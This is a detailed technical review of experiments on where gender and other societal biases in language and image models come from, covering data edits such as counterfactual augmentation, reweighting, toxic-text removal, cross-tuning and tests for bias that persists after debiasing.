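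The noise matters more than usual here because the researchers chose only pairs on which the original checkpoint got the stereotypical sentence right and the other wrong. The gap on these pairs was therefore 100 points by construction. The model probably failed some of them by chance, so a rerun on the original text would be likely to show a smaller gap even without any edits. A researcher who compared the edited model with the original checkpoint would credit the edit with this improvement. The comparison with reruns on the original text avoids this mistake.

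Reruns from a shared checkpoint still leave out the variation that comes from the start of training. For Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021), in *The MultiBERTs*, this is the difference between a claim about one particular model and a claim about the procedure that produced it. To study procedures, they trained 25 copies of BERT that differ only in their initial parameters and the order of the training text. They recommend a paired design, in which each model that receives the intervention has a counterpart with the same seed that doesn't. The estimated effect is

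δ = (average score with the intervention) − (average score without it)

Suppose models from three seeds have bias gaps of 20, 30 and 25 points before CDA and 16, 25 and 22 points after it. The gaps vary so much between seeds that the before and after ranges overlap. But the gap falls for each seed, by 4, 5 and 3 points, so the effect is fairly consistent.

To estimate the uncertainty in δ, Sellam and colleagues draw random samples of seeds and test items, allowing repeats in both, and recalculate δ. They do this many times and form a confidence interval from the spread of the results. As an example, they study CDA and gender bias in coreference resolution, using 25 models pretrained with each of two versions of CDA. They report that the method can reveal effects that a single model might not. However, it requires a lot of computation, since pretraining each copy of BERT took about four and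 a half days on 16 specialised processors.

### Training small models from scratch

Trhlik and colleagues avoided most of the computation needed to pretrain a large model by using a BabyLM, a small-data model named after a research competition. Entrants train models on about 100 million words, roughly as many as a 13-year-old may have encountered, from sources such as children's books, subtitles and speech addressed to children. Their model has a design similar to BERT's and takes about 30 hours of processor time to train. They could therefore edit the entire corpus and train from scratch, so the model could not retain a bias from earlier training.

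Male words make up 2.07% of the original corpus and female words 1.03%. Counterfactual data augmentation (CDA) balanced the two but enlarged the corpus by about 59%. All the models trained for the same number of steps, so while the original model made 20 passes through its corpus, the CDA model would have made only about 20 / 1.59 ≈ 12.6. A drop in bias might therefore have come from less repetition rather than from the balancing.

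As a matched control, the researchers duplicated an equal number of random sentences in the corpus. This reduced the bias score only slightly, whereas CDA clearly curbed it. Both changes slowed the model's progress on tests of grammar and basic knowledge by about the same amount. Across nine BabyLMs, bias and performance had a correlation of 0.83, so a model that has learned less will usually look less biased. But the duplicated sentences held back learning about as much as CDA did, without the same drop in bias, so poorer learning cannot account for most of CDA's effect. The researchers repeated the CDA run with four seeds and found only minor variation.

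They then used the same approach to test whether toxic text contributes to societal bias. Automatic classifiers labelled 3.39% of the sentences as toxic or hateful. Deleting these sentences reduced the bias score considerably and performance slightly. Deleting the same number of harmless sentences hurt performance just as much but did not reduce bias as much. The reduction in bias therefore seems to be due at least partly to removing toxic text, not just to shrinking the corpus.

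A third version of the corpus kept the information in the toxic sentences. The researchers used a much larger language model, Llama-3.3-70B, to rewrite each sentence without the toxicity, and discarded the few it could not clean up. Performance improved slightly, but the bias score fell surprisingly little. Trhlik and colleagues suggest that the rewriting may have introduced the larger model's own style and biases into the corpus. A simpler possible explanation is that the rewrites kept the stereotypes in politer language, because the prompt asked the model not to change the meaning of the sentences. If so, deletion may have worked because it removed the sentences' claims about people as well as their tone. One could test this by separately deleting the toxic sentences that mention a social group and those that are merely abusive.

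The last edit was perturbation augmentation, a method from Qian and colleagues (2022). It uses a trained language model instead of a word list to change the gender, race or age of a person in a passage, along with any words that depend on that attribute. In one passage from the BabyLM corpus, Catherine becomes Cameron and "she" becomes "he". Unlike most forms of CDA, the procedure included non-binary people. Trhlik and colleagues left age out because changing it produced more errors. The procedure altered 84.9% of the passages, 79.0% by gender and 5.9% by race.

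Perturbation reduced bias more than CDA did and slightly improved performance. Qian and colleagues had found the same with RoBERTa, using roughly 800 times as much compute. The reason it worked is less clear. Trhlik and colleagues suggest that the rewritten text is more varied, covers more groups and may have better word order in some badly written sentences. An improvement in word order has nothing to do with debiasing. A suitable control would have the same language model rewrite the passages without changing anyone's gender or race.

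### Small models and limited measures

BabyLMs take little compute to train, which is useful only if their results carry over to larger models. To check this, Trhlik and colleagues applied several existing debiasing methods to both BERT and a BabyLM and compared the changes in bias and performance. The changes had a canonical correlation of 0.98. This is encouraging, but a canonical correlation uses the weighted combinations of bias and performance that match best, so it can easily be high when there are only a handful of methods to compare. The methods also all act after pretraining, so the agreement does not directly show that the two models respond in the same way to changes in the pretraining data. The similar result for perturbation augmentation is more relevant, although it is a single case.

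BERT is itself a poor stand-in for current systems because it learns by filling in missing words, while most large language models predict the next token. Trhlik and colleagues say that results from one kind of model cannot replace work on the other. They recommend using BabyLMs to find promising methods, which researchers would then test on larger models.

The measures also limit what these experiments show. The bias score is the average of StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, both intrinsic measures. The small models do not understand language well enough for more demanding tests of behaviour on a task. So the experiments show that toxic sentences affect the model's preference between two pieces of text, but not that a classifier built on the model would recognise fewer female surgeons because of them. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues found weak correlations between intrinsic and extrinsic measures,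 so it would be unwise to assume that it would. The experiments on Pythia and OLMo 2 come closer to measuring behaviour because the models have to answer questions, though WinoBias sentences are artificial too.

### Interpreting a success

When an edit reduces bias and a matched control does not, the property that the edit changed is a cause of the bias. By this standard, the evidence that gender balance is a cause is fairly good, because edits to pronouns or other gendered words reduced bias in three model families, at different stages of training and with different measures. The evidence for toxicity is weaker, since it comes from one small model and one intrinsic score. As Nadkarni and colleagues caution, neither result shows that the property is the sole cause. Whether being a cause means that the fault lay in the specification is a separate question.

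A successful swap also leaves some doubt about why the bias fell. Changing "he" to "she" near a profession removes an example of the stereotype and adds an example against it. The bias could fall because the model no longer receives the stereotypical examples, or because the new examples counteract what it had already learned. The first explanation would suggest that text of this kind was helping to create or maintain the bias, while the second would show only that the bias is reversible. The Pythia result is especially open to the second explanation, because the model saw the edited text only after training on 93% of its data in the original form. Replacing gendered pronouns with "they" would test the first explanation better, because it removes the stereotypical examples without adding opposite ones.

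### Interpreting a failure

A failed edit is harder to interpret, because the training data may still be the source of the bias if the researcher edited the wrong documents. Searches for relevant text are crude and can match a document that mentions a nurse in its first paragraph and uses "she" for someone else in the tenth. In parallel experiments on how OLMo 2 learns facts, Nadkarni and colleagues had GPT-5 judge samples of the documents that their search methods had matched to factual questions. Depending on the dataset and the search method, only 9.8% to 61.3% of the sampled documents contained enough information to answer the question.

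The edit may also be too small. To test how the models learn facts such as the capital of France, the researchers replaced documents that mention both the country and the city. Accuracy on the chosen facts fell but stayed 30.7 to 66.5 points above a baseline that always gives the most common answer. When they replaced every document that mentions either name (17.3% to 43.7% of the documents), the models did not learn the facts at all. If they had tried only the smaller edit, they would have greatly underestimated the role of the data. But replacing so many documents also changes the text's subject matter and vocabulary. Accuracy on the other facts barely changed, which suggests that these side effects were small in this case. For bias, a researcher could vary the share of documents with swapped pronouns and see whether the gap falls steadily as the share rises.

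The edit may also have failed because of proxy cues. A pronoun swap does not change "husband", a first name or the name of a women's college, and the model may learn the association from these instead, much as the biography classifier seemed to do with the word "women". Extending the edit to names and family relationships would help test this. If the bias then falls, the first edit was too narrow.

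Finally, the model may have learned the bias before the edited text began. In the BabyLM trained on the original corpus, bias appeared early and then levelled off, while performance improved more gradually. If larger models develop the same way, editing the data for a few hundred later steps could leave most of the bias in place even though the training data caused all of it. Nadkarni and colleagues raise the same possibility to explain why their edits for factual knowledge only partly worked. Making the same edit at several points in training would test this. If the edit works from the beginning but not later, the model learned the association from early text, and the later text was not enough to undo it.

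## Changing the fine-tuning data

A biography classifier that links surgeons with men may have learned the association from its pretraining corpus, from the labelled biographies used for fine-tuning, or from both. Repeating fine-tuning to test these possibilities takes far less computation than repeating pretraining. Steed and colleagues could fine-tune RoBERTa for a task in four to six hours on one graphics processor, which allowed them to compare about 60 variants.

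The basic design varies either the starting model or the fine-tuning data and holds the other fixed. If a researcher fine-tunes the same pretrained model on original and edited biographies, any difference in bias comes from the edit. If the researcher fine-tunes two different starting models on the same biographies, any difference comes from the starting models. A full comparison needs all four combinations of model and data, because either source alone might produce the bias. Removing just one would then change little, and someone who tried only one edit at a time could wrongly conclude that neither source matters.

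### Reweighting the examples

The simplest edit is reweighting, a method that *Quantifying fairness and discrimination in predictive models* (2022) credits to Kamiran and Calders (2012). The weight for a combination of occupation y and gender z is its expected frequency divided by its observed frequency:

w(y, z) = P(y) P(z) / P(y, z)

The numerator is the share of the data that the combination would have if occupation and gender were independent. Suppose there are 200 biographies, 100 of men and 100 of women, and 40 of the men and 10 of the women are surgeons. Surgeons make up a quarter of the data and men half, so under independence male surgeons would make up 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.125 of it. They actually make up 40 / 200 = 0.2, so their weight is 0.125 / 0.2 = 0.625.

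| Group | Biographies | Expected share | Observed share | Weight | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Male surgeons | 40 | 0.125 | 0.20 | 0.625 | 25 |
| Female surgeons | 10 | 0.125 | 0.05 | 2.5 | 25 |
| Other men | 60 | 0.375 | 0.30 | 1.25 | 75 |
| Other women | 90 | 0.375 | 0.45 | 0.83 | 75 |

During training, the algorithm multiplies the error on each biography by its weight. Surgeons still make up a quarter of the weighted data, but half of them are now women.

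*Balancing out Bias* (2021) describes a stronger version, which weights each example in inverse proportion to the frequency of its combination of gender and occupation, so that all four groups count equally. This also breaks the link between gender and surgery, but it doubles the weighted share of surgeons to 50%, which would probably make the classifier more likely to predict "surgeon" for everyone. Instead of weighting examples, one can delete them until every group is as small as the smallest. Here that would leave 10 biographies in each group and discard 160 of the 200.

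Reweighting does not remove every useful proxy cue. If a military career is more common among male surgeons than among other men, it still helps predict surgery after reweighting, and it still favours men. The method also adds no new information about female surgeons, since it only gives the same ten biographies more weight.

### Why weights can lose their effect

A more basic problem is that the weights on training examples may stop mattering as training continues. They determine which mistakes a small model makes when it can't classify every example correctly. A large network can often classify the whole training set correctly, so it doesn't have to choose which examples to get wrong.

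The usual training loss shows why. For an example with weight w, the loss in a two-way classification is

w · log(1 + e^(−m))

where m is the margin, a measure of how strongly the network favours the correct answer. Once m is large, the loss is close to w · e^(−m), which equals e^(−(m − log w)). A weight of 2.5 therefore has about the same effect as subtracting log 2.5 ≈ 0.9 from the margin. This is a substantial change when the margin is 1 and a negligible one when it is 20. Training keeps enlarging the margins even after the network has stopped making mistakes, so the influence of the weights fades. For linear models, Soudry and colleagues (2017) had proved that the boundary between the classes ends up as far as possible from the nearest examples on either side, and its position does not depend on the weights.

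Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, tested whether the same happens in realistic networks. They trained networks to classify photographs as cats or dogs, with weights ranging from 256 to 1 in favour of cats to 256 to 1 in favour of dogs. The weights had a large effect early in training. After 1,000 epochs (passes through the training data), the share of test images labelled as dogs had no clear relation to the weights. Networks trained with different weights also agreed on individual images about as often as networks that differed only in their random seed.

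They found the same pattern when they fine-tuned BERT to recognise paraphrases, but models with the most extreme importance weights took over 100 epochs to settle. BERT users typically stop after three or four epochs, when the weights may still have a considerable effect. L2 regularisation, which penalises large parameters and so keeps the margins from growing without limit, restored some of the weights' effect. Deleting examples from one class also changed the networks' predictions when weighting did not. Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, later gave a theoretical account of these results.

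Byrd and Lipton weighted whole classes rather than combinations of class and gender, but the argument about margins applies to both. If reweighting fails to reduce bias, the cause may therefore be the method rather than a bias inherited from pretraining. A researcher can check by measuring the bias after each epoch. If it falls at first and then returns as the training error approaches zero, the weights have probably lost their effect. Another check is to repeat the experiment, deleting examples instead of reweighting them.

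### The bias transfer hypothesis

Steed and colleagues coined the term "bias transfer hypothesis" for the idea that the social biases a language model learns in pretraining carry over into harmful behaviour on a task after fine-tuning. If this is right, reducing a model's intrinsic bias before fine-tuning should reduce its extrinsic bias afterwards.

They tested it with RoBERTa on two tasks. One was to predict occupations from the biographies in Bias in Bios, in the version without pronouns and other explicit gender words. The measure of bias was the ratio of the TPRs for women and men. The other task was to identify toxic comments among nearly 130,000 from Wikipedia's discussion pages. Here the measure was how often the classifier wrongly flagged harmless comments that mention an identity term, such as "gay" or "Jewish", relative to its overall rate of false positives. They calculated this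 for 50 terms. (The formula printed in the paper seems to have the labels reversed, but the text is clear.)

They made some changes upstream, meaning before fine-tuning. They added random noise to the model's word vectors, replaced the pretrained model with one that had random parameters, or applied a debiasing method called SentDebias. SentDebias estimates a few directions v₁, …, v_k in which the vectors vary with gender and subtracts the part of each word vector h that lies along them:

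ĥ = h − γ Σ (h · v_j) v_j

Setting γ = 1 removes the gender component. Steed and colleagues also tried much larger values, up to 50, which push the vector far in the opposite direction.

The researchers edited the fine-tuning data. For the biographies, they deleted examples with the more common pronoun in each occupation until the two pronouns were balanced. For the comments, they removed either all those that mention the identity terms or only the toxic ones that do.

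They then compared the bias for each occupation or identity term with its value in the ordinary pretrained and fine-tuned model. The table shows the correlations:

| Change | Occupations | Identity terms |
|---|---|---|
| SentDebias, γ = 50 | 0.96 | – |
| Uniform noise in word vectors | 0.67 | 0.91 |
| Gaussian noise in word vectors | 0.90 | 0.78 |
| No pretraining | 0.93 | 0.64 |
| Balanced pronouns | 0.94 | – |
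| Toxic mentions removed | – | 0.99 |
| All mentions removed | – | 0.93 |

A high correlation means the pattern of bias stayed the same, although its size could have changed. With SentDebias, the size barely changed either. The method reduced the model's intrinsic bias as intended, but the classifier remained about 1.3 times as likely to recognise a male surgeon as a female one.

This result alone is weak evidence about the role of pretraining, because SentDebias changed only the word vectors and the later layers could have kept their own associations. The model without pretraining is more informative. It developed almost the same pattern of bias across occupations, with accuracy not much lower (80.4% against 86.3%), so the biographies are enough to produce the bias.

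### Why balancing the biographies did little

Steed and colleagues balanced the pronouns in the biographies, but the gaps hardly changed. A regression had seemed to support balancing as a way to remove bias learned from the biographies. Across occupations, an increase of 10 percentage points in the share of biographies that use "she" was associated with a 6.5% increase in the TPR ratio, while a large reduction in the model's intrinsic bias was associated with a change of only 0.5%.

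The occupations in the regression differ in many ways besides the number of women in them, perhaps including the gender differences in specialism and wording that De-Arteaga and colleagues suggested. Deleting men's biographies equalises the numbers but doesn't change the wording of the remaining biographies. Steed and colleagues give much the same explanation, describing the share of women as only a proxy for the bias in the data. Fading weights can't be the reason, because Steed and colleagues deleted examples instead of weighting them.

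Another explanation is that the pretrained model supplied the association when the biographies no longer did. A model trained on balanced biographies without pretraining would help separate the two explanations, but the published correlations include such a model for toxic comments and not for biographies.

### Pretraining and task data together

The table below shows the four combinations for the toxicity task. Each number is the correlation with the bias of the ordinary model, which is in the top-left cell.

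| | Original comments | All comments with identity terms removed |
|---|---|---|
| **Pretrained** | 1 (by definition) | 0.93 |
| **Not pretrained** | 0.64 | 0.09 |

Removing the comments changed little in the pretrained model, and removing pretraining left much of the pattern in place. The pattern disappeared only when Steed and colleagues removed both. The effect of editing the fine-tuning data therefore depends on whether the model was pretrained, which statisticians call an interaction.

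This is probably because the model can learn the same association from either pretraining or fine-tuning. RoBERTa's pretraining data included web text that uses "gay" as an insult, so the pretrained model can apply that association even if the word never appears in the fine-tuning data. A model with random parameters starts without the association but can learn it from the labelled comments. According to Steed and colleagues, even a few mentions were enough for it to reproduce the bias.

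The result in the bottom row is less secure than the one in the top row. Without pretraining, the toxicity classifier classified only 67.4% of comments correctly, compared with 94.3% for the pretrained model, and a poor classifier makes more erratic mistakes. The near-zero correlation is also not very surprising, because a model that has never seen a word in training has no basis for treating it as toxic. The result still helps rule out a third route, in which other words in the remaining comments teach the model to rate sentences about particular groups as more toxic. If that had happened, some of the original pattern should have survived.

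The top-right cell is the study's strongest evidence of inherited bias. The identity terms were missing from the fine-tuning data, so the model's treatment of them must have come largely from pretraining. For toxicity, this inherited bias persisted after the researchers removed its most obvious source in the task data. That result counts against the common reading of the study, that pretrained bias doesn't matter, although its effect was hard to detect for occupations. Steed and colleagues also cite Jin and colleagues (2021), who found that an additional round of fine-tuning to reduce bias helped on later tasks.

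### Balanced labels and unlabelled cues

Experiments on images suggest another reason why balancing can fail. In *Balanced Datasets Are Not Enough*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2018) trained networks to label the objects in photographs from the COCO dataset and what people were doing in photographs from the imSitu dataset. They then examined how much the predicted labels revealed about the gender of the people in the photographs.

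Their measure is leakage, the accuracy with which a separate classifier can guess gender from a set of labels. Chance is 50%. If a dataset shows more women than men with plates, for example, then the label "plate" leaks some information about gender. Wang and colleagues calculated leakage for the true labels and for a network's predictions. Since the network makes mistakes, they also corrupted the true labels at random until they were equally inaccurate. They define bias amplification as the difference:

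amplification = leakage from the predictions − leakage from equally inaccurate labels

They then deleted photographs until each object or action appeared about equally often with men and with women.

| Training data | Leakage from true labels | Leakage from predictions | Leakage from equally inaccurate labels | Amplification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO, original | 67.7% | 70.5% | 60.5% | 9.9 |
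| COCO, balanced | 53.2% | 63.2% | 52.9% | 10.4 |
| imSitu, original | 68.3% | 76.9% | 56.5% | 20.5 |
| imSitu, balanced | 54.0% | 74.8% | 53.2% | 21.6 |

Balancing nearly eliminated leakage from the labels but left amplification as high as before, though in COCO the predictions did become less revealing of gender. Wang and colleagues attribute the remaining leakage to unlabelled things in the photographs. Suppose a dataset shows equal numbers of men and women cooking, and children often appear in the cooking scenes. A network may learn to associate children with cooking. If children also appear more often with women in the dataset as a whole, the network will predict "cooking" too often for women. Balancing how often children appear with men and women would require labelling the children first.

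The same explanation may apply to the biographies, where nobody has labelled specialisms or styles of writing, but the image experiment does not establish it. The balanced version of COCO had 6,156 training images, compared with 22,826 in the original, and the network's F1 fell from 53.8 to 42.9. A matched control would delete the same number of images at random. The measure may also overstate the difference, because the classifier received yes-or-no labels in one case and the network's continuous scores, which can carry more information, in the other. Some of the remaining association with gender could also have come from the network's pretraining on ImageNet, another collection of photographs.

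### When new data can overwrite an inherited bias

Wang and Russakovsky (2023), in *Overwriting Pretrained Bias with Finetuning Data*, separated these possibilities more carefully by pretraining their own models. They trained one network to classify faces as male or female, so that its features would be strongly gendered. For comparison, they trained three others to recognise hats, fringes or chubby faces. They then fine-tuned all four on the same 1,024 celebrity photographs to recognise a new attribute, and repeated this for 11 attributes. They measured bias as the difference between the false positive rates for women and men.

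For seven attributes, the gendered network ended up no more biased than the others. It was more biased for the remaining four (earrings, brown hair, blond hair and bags under the eyes). Because the fine-tuning data was identical, the extra bias must have come from pretraining. The network was more likely to inherit bias when the attribute was strongly correlated with gender in the fine-tuning data and harder to learn than gender. The amount of data also mattered. The gendered network caught up with a comparison network after about 512 photographs for earrings, but needed about 4,096 for bags under the eyes.

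In further experiments, they tried to remove the bias by editing the fine-tuning data. They used several pretrained networks, including one called MoCo. In the original data for bags under the eyes, women made up 20% of the people with the attribute, and MoCo's false positive rate was 46 percentage points higher for men. The researchers changed the share of women without changing the test data:

| Share of women | Gap with new photographs | Gap with reweighting |
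|---|---|---|
| 20% | 46 points | 45 points |
| 30% | 27 points | 34 points |
| 40% | 5 points | 17 points |

Performance declined only slightly. With new photographs, the area under the ROC curve (the probability that the network ranks a random face with the attribute above a random face without it) fell from 0.88 to 0.85 after the larger change. Reweighting helped less than the new photographs did. The effect of the weights may have partly faded during training, as Byrd and Lipton would predict, or the new photographs may have helped more because they were more varied.

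These results look much more encouraging than those of Steed and colleagues, who balanced their biographies completely and achieved little. This may be because Wang and Russakovsky created the strong correlation with gender themselves by selecting which photographs to include. Much of the gap may therefore have come from the fine-tuning data, in a form that changing the proportions could easily remove. The biographies contain many natural differences in wording that remain after the proportions are changed.

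The experiments also show that changing the fine-tuning data can remove a bias that came at least partly from pretraining, so a successful edit does not prove that the bias originated in the fine-tuning data. Networks that learn from photographs of wealthy countries tend to do badly on household objects from elsewhere. Wang and Russakovsky took a network pretrained on ImageNet, most of whose images come from wealthier regions, and fine-tuned it on 128 photographs. When 10% of the photographs came from Dollar Street, a more geographically diverse collection, the network recognised 8.4% of the objects in that collection. A network with more diverse pretraining recognised 13.1%. Raising the share of Dollar Street photographs to 20% lifted the ImageNet network to 21.7%, which more than made up for the disadvantage from its pretraining.

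Whether fine-tuning can overwrite a bias also depends on how much of the model it can change. Wang and Russakovsky updated every layer. Salman and colleagues found that pretrained biases persisted even when the new data didn't contain them, and Wang and Russakovsky suggest that they reached this different conclusion because they had frozen some layers. Retraining only the final classification layer is also useful, but as a test of what the representations still contain.

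### Adapting a model without training it

Many users never fine-tune a model and only prompt it. Prompting leaves the model's parameters unchanged, so it would be surprising if its biases disappeared. *Bias after Prompting* (Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues, 2025) measured how closely the biases of prompted models match the models' intrinsic biases, using WinoBias sentences and four language models from the Llama, Falcon and Mistral families.

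Sivakumar and colleagues used the same measure for intrinsic and extrinsic bias to avoid the mismatched measures of earlier studies. For each occupation, they calculated how much more often the model chose it as the answer when the sentence contained a male pronoun than when it contained a female one. They measured intrinsic bias with the model's raw predictions of the next words and extrinsic bias with multiple-choice questions. Across 40 occupations, the correlation between the two was at least 0.94 for every model.

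They also put between 20 and 100 worked examples in the prompt, some of which contradicted gender stereotypes. The correlation remained at 0.90 or above, so the ordering of occupations barely changed. But the average size of the bias in Llama 3 8B fell by almost half, from 27.8% without examples to 15.1% with 100 anti-stereotypical examples concentrated on the most biased occupations.

A more direct instruction could reverse the pattern. When the prompt began with statements such as "all flutists are men" and "all drummers are women", matched to the occupations in the sentence, the correlation in Llama 3 8B fell to −0.62. Matched neutral controls, such as "all people are alive", had almost no effect. With the same kind of anti-stereotypical statements, the correlation in Falcon 40B was still 0.87, so the method does not work reliably across models.

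These findings are compatible with those of Steed and colleagues. Fine-tuning on biographies gives a model hundreds of thousands of new examples with their own biases, which can reproduce or replace what it learned before. A prompt gives it little or nothing new, so the existing associations have more influence. Sivakumar and colleagues make no causal claim. Their two tests use the same sentences and occupations, which also helps explain the high correlations.

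Their comparison of models before and after instruction tuning (fine-tuning on examples of instructions and good responses) is more direct evidence about the role of fine-tuning data. Average intrinsic bias fell from 40.9% to 34.1% in Mistral 7B and from 30.9% to 29.5% in Falcon 40B. Across occupations, bias before tuning correlated with bias after tuning at 0.99 in Mistral and 0.98 in Falcon. Gadhia and colleagues saw a similar pattern across the training stages of OLMo 3. General instruction data seems to change the overall level of gender bias more easily than the ordering of occupations. Neither study edited the instruction data, so different instructions might have changed the ordering too.

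### Swapping the fine-tuning data between models

Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, did change the instruction data, using a design they call cross-tuning. Their study concerns cognitive biases, which are systematic departures from rational judgement, and not societal bias as such. An example is the framing effect, in which a model prefers a treatment with a "90% survival rate" to one with a "10% mortality rate" although the two are equivalent. The design would work equally well for gender bias:

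1. Choose two pretrained models whose usual instruction-tuned versions have different biases. Itzhak and colleagues chose OLMo-7B, which its developers had tuned on a dataset called Tulu-2, and T5-11B, which its developers had tuned on one called Flan.
2. Fine-tune each model on its own instruction data and on the other model's data, with three random seeds for each combination. This produces 12 models.
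3. Measure 32 cognitive biases in every model. Each score is the difference between the model's answers to a neutral question and to one that contains something likely to bias it, on a scale from −1 to 1.
4. Treat the 32 scores as a vector and see which models have similar vectors.

If the instruction data determines the biases, models fine-tuned on the same data should have similar biases, whereas if pretraining determines them, the similarity should be among models with the same pretrained base.

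The pretrained base turned out to matter more. Models that shared a base were an average distance of 1.18 apart, and models with different bases were 1.33 apart. When the researchers grouped the models by instruction data instead, the distances were 1.24 and 1.28, so sharing instruction data made little difference. They summarise such comparisons with a silhouette score, which for each model is

(b − a) / max(a, b)

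where a is its average distance from the others in its group and b is its average distance from the other group. A score of 1 means perfectly separate groups, and a score near 0 means that they overlap. Grouping by pretrained base scored 0.104, compared with 0.028 for instruction data and 0.014 for random groups.

Even the highest of these scores is low, so the base model explains only part of the variation. Changing the random seed also changed individual biases, sometimes enough to make a clear bias almost disappear.

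To save computation, the researchers fine-tuned with LoRA, which trains a relatively small number of additional parameters and leaves the original ones in place. This may also have helped preserve the pretrained model's biases. The researchers found the same grouping in versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that other people had fully fine-tuned, which makes this explanation less likely. But the two pretrained models, OLMo and T5, differ in architecture and size as well as training text, so the experiment can't attribute the biases to the text alone.

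It is also uncertain how far the result extends to societal bias. The 32 measures include stereotyping and favouritism towards one's own group, but the comparison combines them with many others, such as loss aversion. Two models could have similar vectors overall and still differ in how they treat women and men. To test this, a researcher could balance one instruction set for gender, leave the other unchanged, repeat the swap, and measure the models on WinoBias.

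## Checking for bias that remains after outputs improve

A debiased model may give less biased answers while its representations still contain the information that produced the bias. This is superficial debiasing, and it matters because developers often reuse models. Suppose a company fine-tunes a model on balanced biographies until it recognises female and male surgeons equally well. The bias may return if another team trains a new classifier on top of the model, or if a recruiter phrases the question differently.

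Three checks can help detect the problem:

1. Probe the debiased model's representations for the group, or for a stereotype about it.
2. Freeze the model and retrain only its last layer on the original, biased data. If the bias comes back, the representations could still support it.
3. Ask the model for the same judgement in another form, for example by replacing an explicit label with an indirect cue, or by presenting two people together instead of one at a time.

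The first two checks require access to the model's internals. Anyone can run the third, even on a commercial model.

### Hidden bias in word embeddings

The first clear case of hidden residual bias came from word embeddings, the older kind of word vector that does not change with the sentence. Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, examined two methods for removing gender bias from them. Both methods defined the bias of a word w as its projection on a gender direction:

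bias(w) = w · (he − she)

The first method, hard debiasing, came from Bolukbasi and colleagues in 2016. Like SentDebias, it removes the gender component from already trained vectors, except for words gendered by definition, such as "mother". The second, gender-neutral GloVe, trains new vectors and puts most of the gender information into one coordinate, which users can drop.

Gonen and Goldberg point out that most pairs of words remain about as similar as they were before. A little algebra shows why. Let g be the gender direction, scaled to length 1, and let w′ and v′ be the vectors of two words after its removal. The similarity of the original vectors is

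w · v = w′ · v′ + (w · g)(v · g)

Suppose "nurse" and "receptionist" have a similarity of 0.60, and each has a projection of 0.2 towards "she". Removing the gender direction lowers their similarity by only 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, to 0.56. "Nurse" is no longer closer to "she" than to "he", but it is still close to other words that people associate with women.

The researchers ran several tests for this residual bias. In one, an algorithm sorted the 1,000 most gendered words into two clusters without any information about gender. In another, a classifier learned the gender association of 1,000 words and predicted it for 4,000 others. In a third, the researchers counted how many of a word's nearest neighbours had originally leaned male and correlated that number with the word's own original bias.

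| Test | Original vectors | Hard-debiased | Ordinary GloVe | Gender-neutral GloVe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clusters that match gender | 99.9% | 92.5% | 100% | 85.6% |
| Accuracy of the classifier | 98.25% | 88.88% | 98.65% | 96.53% |
| Correlation with neighbours' bias | 0.741 | 0.686 | 0.773 | 0.736 |

The bias had almost disappeared by the methods' own definition, but most of the information remained. WEAT also still detected associations between men's names and career words, and between women's names and family words.

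The clustering result probably overstates how much of this information is stereotype. The most gendered words include "bra" and "breastfeeding" on one side and "rookie" and "training camp" on the other, so an algorithm that separated sports words from words about clothing and childcare would also appear to separate words by gender. The results for professions are more relevant. After hard debiasing, the correlation between a profession's original bias and the bias of its neighbours was still 0.606, down from 0.747.

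### Retraining the last layer

Word embeddings do not make decisions, so these tests could not show whether the remaining associations would affect one. Orgad and colleagues tested this with RoBERTa. They treated each system as a language model with a classifier on top, and proceeded as follows:

1. Fine-tune both parts on either the original task data or a debiased version.
2. Measure the bias in the system's answers and the compression score of a gender probe on its vectors.
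3. Freeze the language model and retrain the classifier on the original data.
4. Measure the bias in the answers again.

They did the same with systems that they had never debiased, which is an essential control because retraining can itself change the bias.

For the biographies, one debiasing method was subsampling, which deletes examples until each occupation has equal numbers of women and men. Oversampling reaches the same balance by repeating examples, and scrubbing deletes names and gendered words. The measure of bias is the correlation between an occupation's TPR gap and its share of women:

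| Fine-tuning data | Compression | Correlation before retraining | Correlation after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4.12 | 0.76 | 0.78 |
| Subsampled | 3.57 | 0.32 | 0.70 |
| Oversampled | 8.52 | 0.73 | 0.81 |
| Scrubbed | 1.70 | 0.70 | 0.71 |

For coreference, they applied CDA to the OntoNotes training data, replaced named people and places with anonymous labels, or did both. The measure is the F1 gap on WinoBias, in points:

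| Fine-tuning data | Compression | Gap before retraining | Gap after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.98 | 6.63 | 6.07 |
| Anonymised | 2.07 | 7.26 | 7.42 |
| CDA | 1.50 | 2.30 | 3.67 |
| Anonymised and CDA | 1.54 | 2.42 | 2.86 |

Subsampling and CDA both look successful before retraining. To see how much of the improvement lasted, one can compute the share of the removed bias that retraining restored:

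share restored = (bias after retraining − bias after debiasing) / (original bias − bias after debiasing)

For subsampling this is (0.70 − 0.32) / (0.76 − 0.32) ≈ 86%, and for CDA it is (3.67 − 2.30) / (6.63 − 2.30) ≈ 32%. If the retrained controls (0.78 and 6.07) replace the original values, the shares become 83% and 36%. When bias is measured by the sum of the absolute TPR gaps, retraining restored 71% of the bias that subsampling had removed and 19% of what CDA had removed. The share is much larger for subsampling than for CDA in all three calculations.

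The compression scores help explain why bias can return after retraining. Subsampling lowered the score only from 4.12 to 3.57, which was not statistically significant. The subsampled biographies still contain "she" and "he", but these words no longer help predict the occupation, so the classifier can stop using gender even though the vectors still encode it. When the classifier is retrained on the original data, gender helps predict occupation again, and the classifier can get it from the same vectors.

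In the coreference experiment, the probe measured something closer to a stereotype. The researchers hid the pronouns and used the probe to predict whether a profession was stereotypically male or female from the vector of the profession word alone. Before fine-tuning, the compression score was 0.96, which means the probe detected no usable information about the stereotype. Ordinary fine-tuning raised the score to 1.98, while fine-tuning with CDA raised it only to 1.50. CDA prevented nearly half of the increase, which left less stereotype information for the retrained classifier to use.

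This comparison does not show that CDA is generally more lasting than subsampling, because the two experiments also differ in task, data and the label the probe predicted. Compression scores are comparable only within a task. Even then, they do not fully predict how much of the gap returns, since CDA alone had a slightly lower score than CDA with anonymised data but regained more of the gap.

In another experiment, Orgad and colleagues froze the pretrained RoBERTa and trained only a classifier on top. The correlation between the gaps and the share of women was 0.84 with the original biographies and 0.16 with the subsampled ones. The vectors were identical in both cases, so the whole improvement came from the classifier.

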